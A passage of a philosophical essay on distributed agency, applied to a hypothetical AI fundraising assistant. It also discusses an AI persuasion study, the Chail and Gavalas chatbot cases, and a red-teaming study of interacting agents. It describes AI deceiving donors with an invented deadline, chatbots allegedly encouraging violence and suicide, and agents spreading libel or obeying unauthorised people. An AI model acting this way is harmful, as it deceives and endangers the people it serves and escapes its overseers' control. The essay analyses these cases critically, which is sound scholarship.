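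A claim that agency is distributed has to be about how an act came about, whose act it is, or what the whole arrangement can do. It cannot be about giving someone or something the capacity to act. The volunteer had that capacity before she saw the script, so nobody can give it to her. The mail program sends the false deadline by the same steps it uses to send the director's newsletter, so if sending the newsletter did not make it an agent, sending the deadline does not either.

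### Whatever makes a difference

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, had the most inclusive view. He helped found actor-network theory, which studies people, machines and objects as parts of a single network of influences. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he counted anything as an actor if it changes the course of another agent's action and some trial would let an observer detect the change. A hammer, a door closer and a shopping list all qualify. Driving in a nail with a hammer, for example, is different from trying to do it without one. Neither condition involves the intentions of the thing or of anyone around it.

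The mail program qualifies, because without it the charity's staff would have to send the message themselves. It qualifies even for the donor who would have given after the phone call alone, because Latour's condition concerns the course of an action as well as its outcome, and she spent part of her morning reading the email. The volunteer qualifies too, but so do the telephone and the spam filter that let the message through. On this view, agency lies in the connections among the people and the system, rather than flowing from one to the other. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* cites a similar idea in Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of airline cockpits, where the whole system of pilots, instruments, checklists and maps flies the aircraft.

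This notion of agency is too broad to be a basis for blame. If the charity wrote to the donor that "the system" had misled her, that would be true by Latour's standard, but it would leave out everyone who could have prevented it. The sociologist Monica Casper raised this objection in 1994, as Timaite and Castelle recount in *Agents without Agency*. She argued that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from the people who have power over them. Followers of Latour can answer that he offered a method for describing how things get done and that blame is a separate inquiry, but then the method does not tell us whose act the phone call was.

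New materialists, who locate causal power in matter itself, also speak of distributed agency. In Karen Barad's version, agency happens within a configuration of people and things, and no one possesses it. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, accepts part of this but objects that it hides one-way influence. An assembly line makes workers keep to its pace, and a theory that denies causal power to a system's parts cannot describe this. In the pledge case, the telephone and the assistant both made a difference, but only the assistant's text introduced the deadline.

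### Agency carried by things

Alfred Gell, a British anthropologist, also counted objects as agents but ranked them lower. In *Art and Agency* (1998), he described primary agents as intentional beings who start chains of events by willing them, and secondary agents as artefacts through which primary agents spread their agency over places and times. One of his examples is a landmine. The soldier who laid it may be asleep miles away when it explodes, but it still gives him the power to hurt people there, and Gell thought a full description of the soldier as an agent would include his mines. People recognise this kind of agency when they infer somebody's purpose from an object.

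This account requires a real intention somewhere in the arrangement, but not in the object, which gets its agency from people. Arielli similarly describes tools as "fossilised" agency. A traffic light, for example, embodies the purposes of planners and engineers even though they are not at the junction.

The mail program fits Gell's account well. An employee switched on automatic posting so that messages would go out without her. A donor who opens one is right to infer that someone at the charity wanted to reach her. The volunteer is a primary agent whatever script she reads, because she has a will of her own.

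The soldier did not know who would step on the mine, but he meant somebody to be hurt. Nobody at the charity meant the assistant to give anyone a false deadline, so it is unclear whose agency the deadline carries. Arielli answers that a trained model contains traces of many people's decisions, which act like forces of different strengths and directions. When someone asks an image generator for a garden in the Impressionist style, Monet's paintings may pull the result towards water lilies more strongly than Degas's work pulls it elsewhere. Arielli calls this vector agency. Old fundraising appeals would pull on the assistant's text in the same way.

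However, a person can influence an outcome without anyone acting on their behalf. Striano points out that it would be odd to hold a writer's parents and schoolteachers responsible for what the writer later writes. The fundraisers whose appeals ended up in the training data have even less to do with this donor.

Arielli also separates agency from authorship, using a dispute between the artist Maurizio Cattelan and Daniel Druet, a sculptor who made many of the wax figures in his installations. French courts rejected Druet's claim to be their author. In Arielli's view, Druet exercised agency because the figures required many decisions about anatomy and expression, but authorship belonged to the person who conceived the works. The volunteer is much like Druet in that she chooses her tone and timing while carrying out an idea that came from elsewhere, but in her case there may be no person who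 conceived it.

### Users, designers and artefacts

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio developed their account with responsibility in mind. They distinguish causal agency, which belongs to anything that produces effects, from intentional agency, which in their view only humans have. The two combine when people act with technology, and Johnson and Verdicchio call this triadic agency. A user with a goal delegates the task of achieving it to a designer, who makes an artefact that supplies the necessary causal power. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, which in the pledge case is the charity.

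Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that used sensor readings to detect when a car was being tested for emissions. The software turned on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and turned it off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Top management had asked for a car that would meet both the emissions standard and certain performance targets. The engineers allegedly realised that they could not deliver this without further investment, did not want to tell their superiors, and added the software instead.

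Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the fraud to the managers, the engineers and the software together, because it needed all three. But they hold that only the managers and engineers could be responsible, because only they had intentions. Their account therefore requires a real intention somewhere in the arrangement, but none in the machine. In this account, artefacts get their agency from people through delegation.

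They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI system, gives it the goal of passing the test cheaply, and gets the same kind of cheating software. The AI system takes the designer's place in the triad but has only causal agency. To assign responsibility, they look at what management was thinking when it delegated the goal, and at an earlier triad in which management commissioned the AI system and human engineers built it. Someone might have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal, or neglected to rule out illegal ones.

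The pledge case is close to this imagined one. The charity is the user, the assistant designs the message, and the mail program is the artefact that delivers it to donors. The developer belongs to an earlier triad. But the volunteer has no obvious place, since she neither commissioned nor designed the message and is not an artefact. One could add her as a fourth party with her own intentions. In the version where she suspects the deadline is false, she may be the only person who comes close to intending to deceive anyone, and an analysis that traced responsibility only to the charity and the developer would miss this.

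Johnson and Verdicchio deny that the AI system has intentions because they think computation and intention are fundamentally different. They admit they have no decisive evidence for this. Someone who agrees with Dennett could keep the triad and attribute an intention to the assistant as designer. The account would still describe how the parties contributed, but its reason for restricting responsibility to humans would need separate support.

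A later framework, summarised by its author in *Behind the Paper*, compares such arrangements by initiative, decision scope, oversight and the attribution of responsibility. The call and the email differ in oversight. The assistant initiated both and chose their wording, but only the call passed through someone who could have stopped it before it reached a donor.

### Dividing agency into flexibility and accountability

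In their edited volume *Distributed Agency* (2017), the linguist Enfield and the anthropologist Kockelman divide agency into two main components, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling whether a behaviour occurs, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability consists of being open to praise or blame, having a right to behave in a certain way, and having a duty to do so.

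Different parties can hold these elements. Enfield (2007), in *Comment on 'Agency'*, compares this to a discovery about grammar. Linguists treated the subject of a sentence as a single thing until they studied languages very different from English and found that it is a cluster of properties, which can be spread over different parts of a clause. The table below applies the six elements to the call and the email.

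| Element | Phone call | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The volunteer | The assistant, within settings that the charity chose |
| Composition | Mostly the assistant | The assistant |
| Anticipation | The volunteer, and the assistant if it can foresee reactions | The assistant, if it can foresee reactions |
| Evaluation | The volunteer and the charity | The charity |
| Entitlement | The volunteer, with the charity's permission | The charity |
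| Obligation | The volunteer, if she agreed to make calls | The charity, if it owes donors news of the campaign |

The mail program is not in the table because it doesn't compose or anticipate anything, and nobody holds it to account. The volunteer's agency comes from more than one source, since the assistant composes the call and the charity entitles her to make it. The definitions of the elements don't explicitly require a mental state, so one can credit the assistant with composing the message without deciding whether it has real intentions. Whether it anticipates the donors' response is more doubtful, because producing text that donors tend to respond to may not amount to foreseeing their response.

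In the same volume, Anya Bernstein's chapter *Agency in State Agencies* (2017) suggests that bureaucracy may be the best model of distributed agency. As a matter moves through an office, agency alternates between individuals and the collective. Unlike an ordinary bureaucratic letter, the email was not handled by any individual when its content took shape.

This way of dividing agency fails to specify how many elements a party needs to be an agent. One party composed the email, and a different party must answer for it. One could call this distributed agency, or one could say that the elements of agency are split between parties and nobody fully exercises it. The table is compatible with both descriptions.

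### Agency as something others ascribe

Timaite and Castelle draw a stronger conclusion from this work. They hold that agency is a status that arises when others treat a system as an agent and hold it accountable, rather than a property the system has more or less of. Some languages show such judgements in their grammar. In languages with ergative case marking, speakers mark the word "boy" differently when the boy throws a rock than when he falls, and in Samoan such markings can show whom speakers regard as an agent.

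AI researchers have generally used the word differently. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions from the mid-1990s. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, an obligation to return favours. Fabian Anicker and colleagues, sociologists whose work Timaite and Castelle draw on, instead study how people tell agents from non-agents, and describe society as licensing things to count as agents. The licence can be literal, as when California granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate on its roads.

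Timaite and Castelle propose asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame the system for a failure, hold it answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think present systems lack agency to the extent that such questions sound absurd. On this account, the assistant needs no intentions, because it gets its agency from the people who treat it as an agent. The volunteer clearly has this status, but the mail program doesn't, even if someone occasionally swears at it. The assistant's status may vary if the staff treat it as a colleague and the donor treats it as software.

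Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that social convention could settle what such systems are. The account is also hard to reconcile with one of Timaite and Castelle's own concerns, that companies will present their products as agents to avoid blame. If agency were only a matter of ascription, a company that convinced everybody its product was an agent would have created one and deceived nobody. Timaite and Castelle could reply that marketing isn't enough, because people or courts would have to hold the system accountable consistently. That makes the account more plausible, but it also means that a volunteer's or donor's beliefs alone cannot make the assistant an agent.

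### Extending a person's agency

Other accounts start with a person and describe how far her agency extends. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the skull, such as a notebook, can be part of someone's thinking. Accounts of extended agency, on which a person's capacity to act grows through tools that remain under her direction, apply a similar idea to action. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a writer. Her text develops through a loop between hand, page and eye. In a second loop, she stands back, decides that a sentence is not what she meant, and rewrites it. Pen and paper support both loops, but the loops are centred on her.

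Extended agency requires a real intention in the person at the centre and none in the tool, and it extends from people to the system. The mail program extends what the charity's staff can do by letting them reach thousands of donors at once, and the script extends what the volunteer can do. For the call to be part of the assistant's extended agency, the assistant would have to be an agent that directed the volunteer as a writer directs a pen. A suggestion she is free to ignore gives it far less control than that.

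The account works least well for the false email, where the trouble began. The charity's staff gave the assistant the goal of 200 pledges, but nobody acted as editor and decided whether the deadline was what they meant. The email was an exercise of the staff's extended agency if directing a tool requires only setting its goal and being able to switch it off, but not if it requires some oversight of what the tool produces. The notion of a tool is not enough to determine which requirement is right.

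Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that people may come to take orders from language models, much as workers for Uber and the delivery company Glovo already take them from apps. In their view, systems that carry out commands by themselves remove humans, and their capacity for disobedience, from the sources of power. If the charity replaced its volunteers with programs, the same plan would need less cooperation from people to succeed.

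### Midtended agency

In midtended agency, a tool helps to form a person's intention. Barandiaran and Almendros require the tool to be an external system with generative capacities of its own. It must intervene actively in the person's thinking while she writes, designs or works something out, and she must shape what it does in turn. She must also take the result as her own. They have in mind autocomplete that has learned a writer's style and finishes her sentences, so that words she did not write can still seem hers.

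A volunteer would be in this position if she drafted the script herself while the assistant completed her sentences, but not if she received a finished script. If she typed "Our sponsor will match your gift", the assistant added "until Friday", and she carried on as if she had been about to write that, the intention to mention a deadline would have formed between her and the assistant. The mail program doesn't help anyone form intentions, so midtended agency never applies to it.

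Midtended agency requires a real intention only in the person. The person and the system influence each other, but the system's influence on the person is what distinguishes midtended agency from ordinary tool use. One can object that helping someone form an intention does not change whose intention it is. Friends finish each other's sentences, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that another human can play the generative role. If the volunteer reads the completed sentence and keeps it, she is the one who intends to mention Friday. Barandiaran and Almendros's point may still hold as a claim about how she came to intend it. Someone who never noticed that the deadline was a suggestion has had less chance to reject it than someone who received it in a script.

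### Acting together

Joint agency is more demanding. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to do something together when each intends that they do it, each intends that they do it by way of both their intentions and through compatible plans, and all this is common knowledge between them. Two people who both intend to paint a house together do not share an intention in this sense if one insists on red all over, the other insists on blue, and they cannot reconcile their plans. Two people who both want to go to New York also do not share an intention if one plans to get them there by locking the other in the boot of a car.

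This requires each participant to have a real intention, so the volunteer and the assistant can share an intention only if the assistant has one. Dennett's followers might grant that it does, and might point to its outward readiness to adjust its plans, for example if it rewrote the list when the volunteer said she could not phone before noon. But if the volunteer thinks of the assistant as a source of scripts, she does not intend that the two of them raise money together, so there is no joint action, whatever the assistant's aims are. In the rehearsal version, she does not intend to raise money from anyone during the call.

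Even in a favourable case, a person and an AI assistant could have joint agency over only part of what happens. A volunteer who believes the deadline is real may intend that she and the assistant raise 200 pledges, but she does not share an intention to deceive donors. Their joint agency would then cover the fundraising but not the deception.

Margaret Gilbert explains acting together by a joint commitment rather than by matching personal intentions. Two people who walk together have each expressed their readiness to be committed to doing so as a body, and both know this. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if one wanders off without a word, the other has standing to complain. The volunteer would be jointly committed with the assistant only if she owed it her part of the work and it could hold her to this. A reminder from the assistant that she is behind with her calls has the form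 of a complaint, but it's doubtful that she has wronged the assistant.

Bratman does not think that such obligations are essential to acting together. Two singers could perform a duet even if each had said that they might stop at any time and that they owed the other nothing. If he is right, the assistant isn't excluded just because nobody can owe it anything. But outward cooperation and even real intentions aren't enough for acting together if Gilbert is right.

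On either account, the volunteer can act jointly with the charity's other volunteers and its staff. The mail program can't take part, because it has no intentions to share and cannot make commitments. Joint agency arises between parties that are already agents and isn't passed from one to another, so it is a poor model of how recipients could become agents.

### Organisations as agents

An organisation may be an agent over and above its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an intentional agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. List argues that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Social scientists need to attribute goals to such bodies to make sense of their behaviour, and if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property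 to it, we have provisional reason to believe that it has that property.

List and Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency together, have shown that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose a charity's three trustees agree to run a phone campaign if, and only if, money is short and phoning works. One trustee accepts both claims, another accepts only that money is short, and the third accepts only that phoning works. Two trustees therefore accept that money is short, and two accept that phoning works, but two oppose the campaign. The charity cannot consistently adopt all three majority views. If its rule is to vote on each reason and act on the results, it will run a campaign that most of its trustees oppose.

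Acting together does not by itself create a group agent. According to List, workers on strike remain individual agents even if they share an intention. The charity is a better candidate for a group agent because it has rules for forming and pursuing aims, and the target of 200 pledges is plausibly its own. The members give the organisation agency through these rules, and it gives agency back to individuals through their roles. The volunteer is an agent in her own right who also acts for the charity, while the mail program is part of the charity's equipment.

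For a group to be an agent, the organisation must have beliefs and goals in the functional sense that List's conditions describe, but its software need not have any. List thinks AI systems can meet the same conditions, and even suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. The pledge case could therefore contain two non-human agents, the charity and the assistant. It would take more to show that these two, the volunteer and the mail program together form another agent. The charity's target, the assistant's pursuit of it and the volunteer's willingness to help seem to explain everything that happened, so by List's argument there is no reason to posit another agent.

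The assistant might also be a member of the group agent, as an employee might be. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, an academic event held by the Institute for Ethics in AI, listed this among its open questions. Membership might matter if the charity let the assistant help form its aims, but the charity does not do this when it only gives the assistant a target.

Critics of group agency can accept that attributing goals to organisations is convenient but deny that it is necessary. Someone who knew enough about the trustees, their votes and their rules might be able to explain the campaign without mentioning any goal of the charity. List's argument depends on such explanations being worse, not just longer. The argument also establishes only intentional agency, since List treats moral agency as a further requirement.

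### Acting in someone's name

Kirk Ludwig developed an account of proxy agency to explain how one person's act can count as another's, or as a group's. When a spokesperson announces a company's merger, the company has announced it, though the directors said nothing. Ludwig explains this through roles that people create by accepting rules. The company gives someone the role of spokesperson, the people concerned accept that certain words from a person in that role count as the company's announcement, and she intentionally speaks in that role. The company's members contribute by helping to maintain this arrangement.

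Authority passes from the principal to the proxy, and the resulting act counts as the principal's. The people who set up the role and the person who fills it must have real intentions, but the AI system need not have any. The proxy also need not share the principal's aim. For example, a volunteer who makes calls for a charity only to pass the time can still speak for it.

The volunteer is therefore a proxy for the charity when she knowingly phones donors in its name. She isn't a proxy for the assistant, because the assistant could not give her that role and the donor does not take the call as the assistant's statement. The email also counts as coming from the charity, but the mail program is a tool rather than a proxy, because it delivers words that have the charity's authority without acting in any role.

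Software already comes closer to a proxy's position than this. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) discusses Google's plan for an AI system called Duet to attend online meetings on a user's behalf and deliver talking points, and asks whether colleagues will put up with talking to it. If everyone accepts Duet's statements as the absent user's, they may have the same standing as a spokesperson's. Under Ludwig's stricter condition, Duet would be a proxy agent only if it could act intentionally. Otherwise, the user would be making statements through an instrument.

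The concept of a proxy is harder to apply when someone exceeds their authority. The charity authorised the volunteer to talk to donors, but presumably not to tell them falsehoods. The donor cannot see the limits of that permission and has good reason to believe that the charity is speaking to her. The same is true in the rehearsal version, although there the volunteer does not intend to speak for the charity to a real donor. Authorisation alone does not settle whether such calls count as the charity's acts, and the law of principal and agent has its own rules for this.

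The table sets out what each account requires and how it classifies the volunteer and the mail program.

| Account | Conditions | Where it requires a real intention | Volunteer | Mail program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latour | Makes a detectable difference to another agent's course of action | Nowhere | An actor | An actor |
| Gell | A primary agent wills events; a secondary agent carries a primary agent's purpose | In a person | A primary agent | A secondary agent of the charity |
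| Johnson and Verdicchio | A user delegates a goal, a designer makes an artefact, and the artefact supplies causal power | In a person | An intentional agent outside the basic triad | Part of the triadic agency, but not responsible |
| Enfield and Kockelman | Elements of flexibility and accountability, possibly held by different parties | Not explicitly anywhere | Controls the call and can answer for it | Holds none of the elements |
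| Ascribed agency | Others treat something as an agent and hold it accountable | Not in the thing that counts as an agent | An agent | Not an agent |
| Extended agency | A tool enlarges a person's capacity to act and stays under her direction | In the person directing the tool | An agent whose reach the script extends | A tool of the charity's staff |
| Midtended agency | A generative system helps to form a person's intention as she works, and she takes the result as her own | In the person | Only if she and the assistant draft the script together | Does not qualify |
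| Joint agency, Bratman | Each intends that they act together through fitting plans, with common knowledge | In every participant | With staff, yes; with the assistant, only if both have the right intentions and know it | Cannot take part |
| Joint agency, Gilbert | Parties openly commit themselves as a body, and none can cancel alone | In every participant, as readiness to be committed | With staff, yes; with the assistant, doubtful | Cannot take part |
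| Group agency | An organisation has beliefs and goals and can act on them | In the organisation, in a functional sense | An agent who also acts for the charity | Part of the charity's equipment |
| Proxy agency, Ludwig | A principal assigns a role, others accept it, and the proxy intentionally acts in it | In the principal and the proxy | The charity's proxy when she knowingly speaks for it | An instrument that delivers the charity's words |

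## How people and software come to act on simulated intent

The assistant's text has no effect on a donor until a person or program acts on it. "Uptake" means that a person or program treats an output as a reason, an instruction or an input for its next step. A volunteer who reads the script and goes home has not taken it up. One who phones the donors on the list but leaves out the deadline has taken up part of it.

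People and software come to act on simulated intent in several ways, which can differ in whose aim the act served, who worked out the plan, and who could have stopped it. Being able to stop an act requires a reason as well as an opportunity. The volunteer who believes in the deadline can put the phone down at any moment, but she knows of no reason to. The employee who switched on automatic posting would have had a reason to stop the email if she had read it, but it went out before she could.

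### How a person takes up an output

Someone who takes advice already has an aim and wants help with it. When the volunteer asks what time donors are likely to be at home, she already wants to raise money, and the assistant's answer, "after six", contributes only the timing. She can weigh that answer against what she knows about the donors. "Mention the deadline" is also advice, but she can't weigh it properly without finding out whether the deadline exists. She can still reject it, but she may see no reason to.

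Someone who follows an instruction does not judge each step on its merits. A volunteer who rings a donor because his name is next on the list treats the decision to call him as already made. If the charity told its volunteers to work through the assistant's list, the charity supplies the aim and the authority, and the assistant supplies the plan. The volunteer can still refuse, and the charity can withdraw the list. Psychologists can test whether people feel that their actions are less their own when they follow a machine's instructions.

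Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants. Before she heard about the deadline, the donor meant to keep her money. When she gives, she is pursuing her own aim, but she would not have had it without the message. The plan for changing her mind came from the assistant. She can stop at any point before she pays.

In shared pretence, both sides treat the text as part of a game or an exercise. When the volunteer practises a call with the assistant, the wish for a donation belongs to the characters, while she herself wants to get better at phoning. The script may be identical to one for a real call, and she can stop whenever she likes. Pretence is harmless only if everyone affected knows about it, and in the rehearsal version of the pledge case the donor does not. It can also fail when a player starts to act seriously on lines that began as a game.

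People can do paid work without sharing the aim of whoever commissioned it. A caller employed by an agency to read a charity's script may care only about the hourly wage, and would read another charity's script on the same terms. The aim and the plan come from whoever commissioned the calls, or appear to if that was an AI agent. The caller can quit, but would lose the wage.

A single conversation can combine several of these. When a chatbot answers a practical question in the voice of a romantic partner, it is hard to tell whether the user has taken advice, changed his mind or played along.

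### A fundraising contest between AI and canvassers

A study of persuasion is similar to the pledge case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. They registered the designs of their four experiments before collecting data. Three measured changes of opinion and the fourth measured donations.

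For the donation experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best results. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told it to ask for donations by giving concrete facts about what individual gifts achieve. Participants chatted with the model or a canvasser, typically for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

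Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. The difference was 14.7 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The researchers set the aim and the general strategy, while the model worked out what to say at each turn. Participants could keep the whole pound, and could end the conversation after the second exchange. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The result therefore shows that text from a model can move people to act, but not that they acted because they thought the model wanted something. The model could have produced this result without having an aim of its own. The canvassers, too, may have had no aim beyond earning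 their fee and perhaps a prize.

The opinion experiments suggest that the model did so well because it wrote more, and faster, than people could. Participants rated a policy before and after a conversation, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval -1.7 to 1.6). The donation experiment did not test a slowed-down AI, so it is less certain that the volume of text explains the donations.

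Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. This finding matters more for the false deadline. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers infer that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy such systems. In the pledge case, the donor had the last chance to stop the gift but was badly placed to see why she should. The charity was much better placed because it could ask the sponsor.

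The stakes were low, because participants were giving away part of a pound they had just received. All the conversations were between strangers over text, and a canvasser's skills may matter more face to face. The effect on giving also appears to have been brief. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The conversation seems to have led to a single gift but not to a lasting aim of supporting the charity. A donor can therefore do what the assistant's plan requires without adopting its target.

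### R v Chail: a plan older than the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was armed and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

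Chail had chosen his aim and target and obtained a weapon by the time he told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records that he told a psychiatrist he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. That spring he applied for several military and police jobs, and he admitted that he had made some of the applications to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for information about the royal Christmas, and in November he bought the weapon. He joined Replika on 2 December and told the chatbot three days later that he was an assassin.

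Much of this depends on what Chail said about himself, and he was not a reliable witness. He wrote in his journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying. He told another psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months and had exaggerated the time in earlier accounts. But even two months of planning would have begun before he had the app, and the searches and the purchase do not depend on his word. Hilliard was sure that the job applications had the purpose Chail gave for them, and concluded that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic.

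Chail later asked the chatbot, on 22 December, whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. One psychiatrist thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought that its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail also said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive. The conversations may therefore have affected his resolve and timing, even though his aim came from elsewhere.

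It is hard to say which kind of uptake this was. The question about timing was a request for advice, but he put it to a character he was having a romance with. At one point he asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, which suggests that he partly saw the exchange as make-believe. The judge found that by Christmas he had lost touch with reality and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

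Chail also abandoned the plan himself. On 11 December, when he said that he would probably die, the chatbot had replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds, realised that he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. The judge accepted that this was why he stopped. The same chatbot produced text that supported the plan and text that, on Chail's account, helped to end it. A consistent goal in the chatbot does not explain both very well. A simpler explanation is that it mostly answered in keeping with whatever he brought up, and that his state of mind determined which of its replies he acted on.

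Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital. He reduced the terms because of Chail's mental disorder but held that Chail's responsibility was still significant, partly because the idea and the early steps came before the psychosis.

### Gavalas v. Google: missions that a chatbot allegedly supplied

In a more recent case, the order of events is disputed. On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, who had killed himself in October 2025 at the age of 36. It was the first such suit over Google's chatbot Gemini (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI already faced similar claims. The following account is the father's and has not been tested at trial.

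Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini persuaded his son that it was conscious, that the two were husband and wife, and that he had to free it from captivity. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the chatbot then allegedly gave him "missions" over several days, including one to intercept a vehicle at a site near Miami International Airport. He allegedly drove more than 90 minutes to get there, prepared for violence, and nobody was harmed only because the vehicle never appeared. The father alleges that Gemini then encouraged his son to die. CBS News reported the claim that it presented death as the way for the two to be together.

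If the account is accurate, the person and the chatbot had very different roles from those in Chail's case. Chail already had an aim and a target, and he asked the chatbot for reassurance. Jonathan Gavalas would have got the aim, the place and the task from the chatbot's output, and contributed the journey and his readiness to act. No one at Google wanted this to happen, and the nearest thing to an originator would be a character the model generated during the conversation.

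According to the father, his son also asked Gemini whether they were in a role-playing game so realistic that the player could no longer tell it was a game, and Gemini dismissed the doubt. On another occasion, the son allegedly sent it a photograph of a nearby car's number plate, and it replied as if it had looked up the plate and found that the car belonged to people who were following him. People who share a pretence can normally step outside it and ask what is real. If the reply only continues the story, the person asking has lost one of the means of stopping.

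Google expressed condolences and denied that it had designed Gemini to encourage violence or self-harm. It said that the chatbot had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Jonathan Gavalas to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Both sides could be right about what the chatbot wrote, since a long conversation can include both hotline referrals and a mission. That would leave open why Gavalas acted on the mission and not the referrals. His father also alleges that his son's account triggered 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody intervened. If so, Google was among those who could have stopped what happened.

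The order of the conversation would be important evidence, because a user may mention an idea in passing, the chatbot may elaborate on it, and a week later it may look like the chatbot's invention. The excerpts in the complaint aren't enough to rule this out, because the father's lawyers chose them to support his case. One could tell from the full log who introduced each idea. In April 2026, AI Law Wiki recorded that Google had not yet filed an answer or a motion, and that the first case conference was due on 2 June.

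Another lawsuit suggests that an aim can also form in stages. Fortune reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. If that is true, he was already afraid, but his fear of his mother came at least partly from the conversation, so neither he nor ChatGPT could be called the sole source of the aim.

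### Executing an output and adopting a goal

Software can also act on an output, though programs differ in how much they do with it. The mail program just executes what it receives. Suppose the charity replaces it with a second AI agent in charge of publicity, and the assistant sends this agent the message "Make sure every donor knows about Friday's deadline." The second agent would have to work out how to reach the goal the assistant supplied. It might write a notice for the website, shorten it for text messages and put off the newsletter to make room.

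The two kinds of recipient can look the same when everything goes smoothly, because both may just send an email. One way to tell them apart is to block the recipient's usual route, leave another open, and see whether the recipient finds another way to the same end. The assistant must produce no output during the test, or the recipient may only be carrying out the assistant's second plan.

| Recipient | Obstacle | If it only executes the output | If it has adopted the end |
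|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | The mailing list rejects the message | Reports an error or tries the same delivery again | Would have to find a channel that nobody had set up for it |
| Publicity agent | The mailing list rejects the message | Reports the failure and waits | Puts the notice on the website |
| Volunteer | A donor's number is out of service | Moves on to the next name | Looks for another number or writes to the donor |

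The obstacle has to be one that nobody planned for. Engineers often give a mail program a second server to use when the first one fails, and a program that switches servers is still following their instructions. The alternatives also have to include an equally easy one that does not serve the goal. An agent that tries every tool it has will eventually find one that works, which would show only that it kept trying things.

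Gervais and Nay also put obstacles in an AI agent's way, but they were testing whether it would keep to a task that people had given it. The test here is whether a recipient has taken on a goal from another system's output. The test doesn't require a mind, and an agent that passes it may have a goal only in Dung's minimal sense.

Failing the test is harder to interpret. A recipient may stop because it never adopted the end, lacked the skill to find another route, or had a rule against the only route left. A person may also stop because she has reconsidered. Passing can mislead too. A volunteer who can't reach a donor by phone and writes to him instead may be trying to raise money for a charity she has always supported. Testing whether she has also adopted the deadline story would require blocking the story itself, for instance by having the sponsor deny it. If she then looks for an honest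 way to ask for money, raising money was her end and the story was only a means she had accepted.

### Agents that act on one another's output

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched AI agents do this in a shared environment. In *Agents of Chaos*, they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to long-term memory, software tools and messaging. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them fail.

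Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread between agents and that agents shared libellous claims. Each agent could rewrite the files that held its memory and operating instructions, so a message from another agent could affect its behaviour long after the exchange. Agents also acted on requests from people who had no authority over them. But some attempts at manipulation failed, and in one case agents coordinated with each other about suspicious requests, so agents can pass on warnings as well as unsafe practices.

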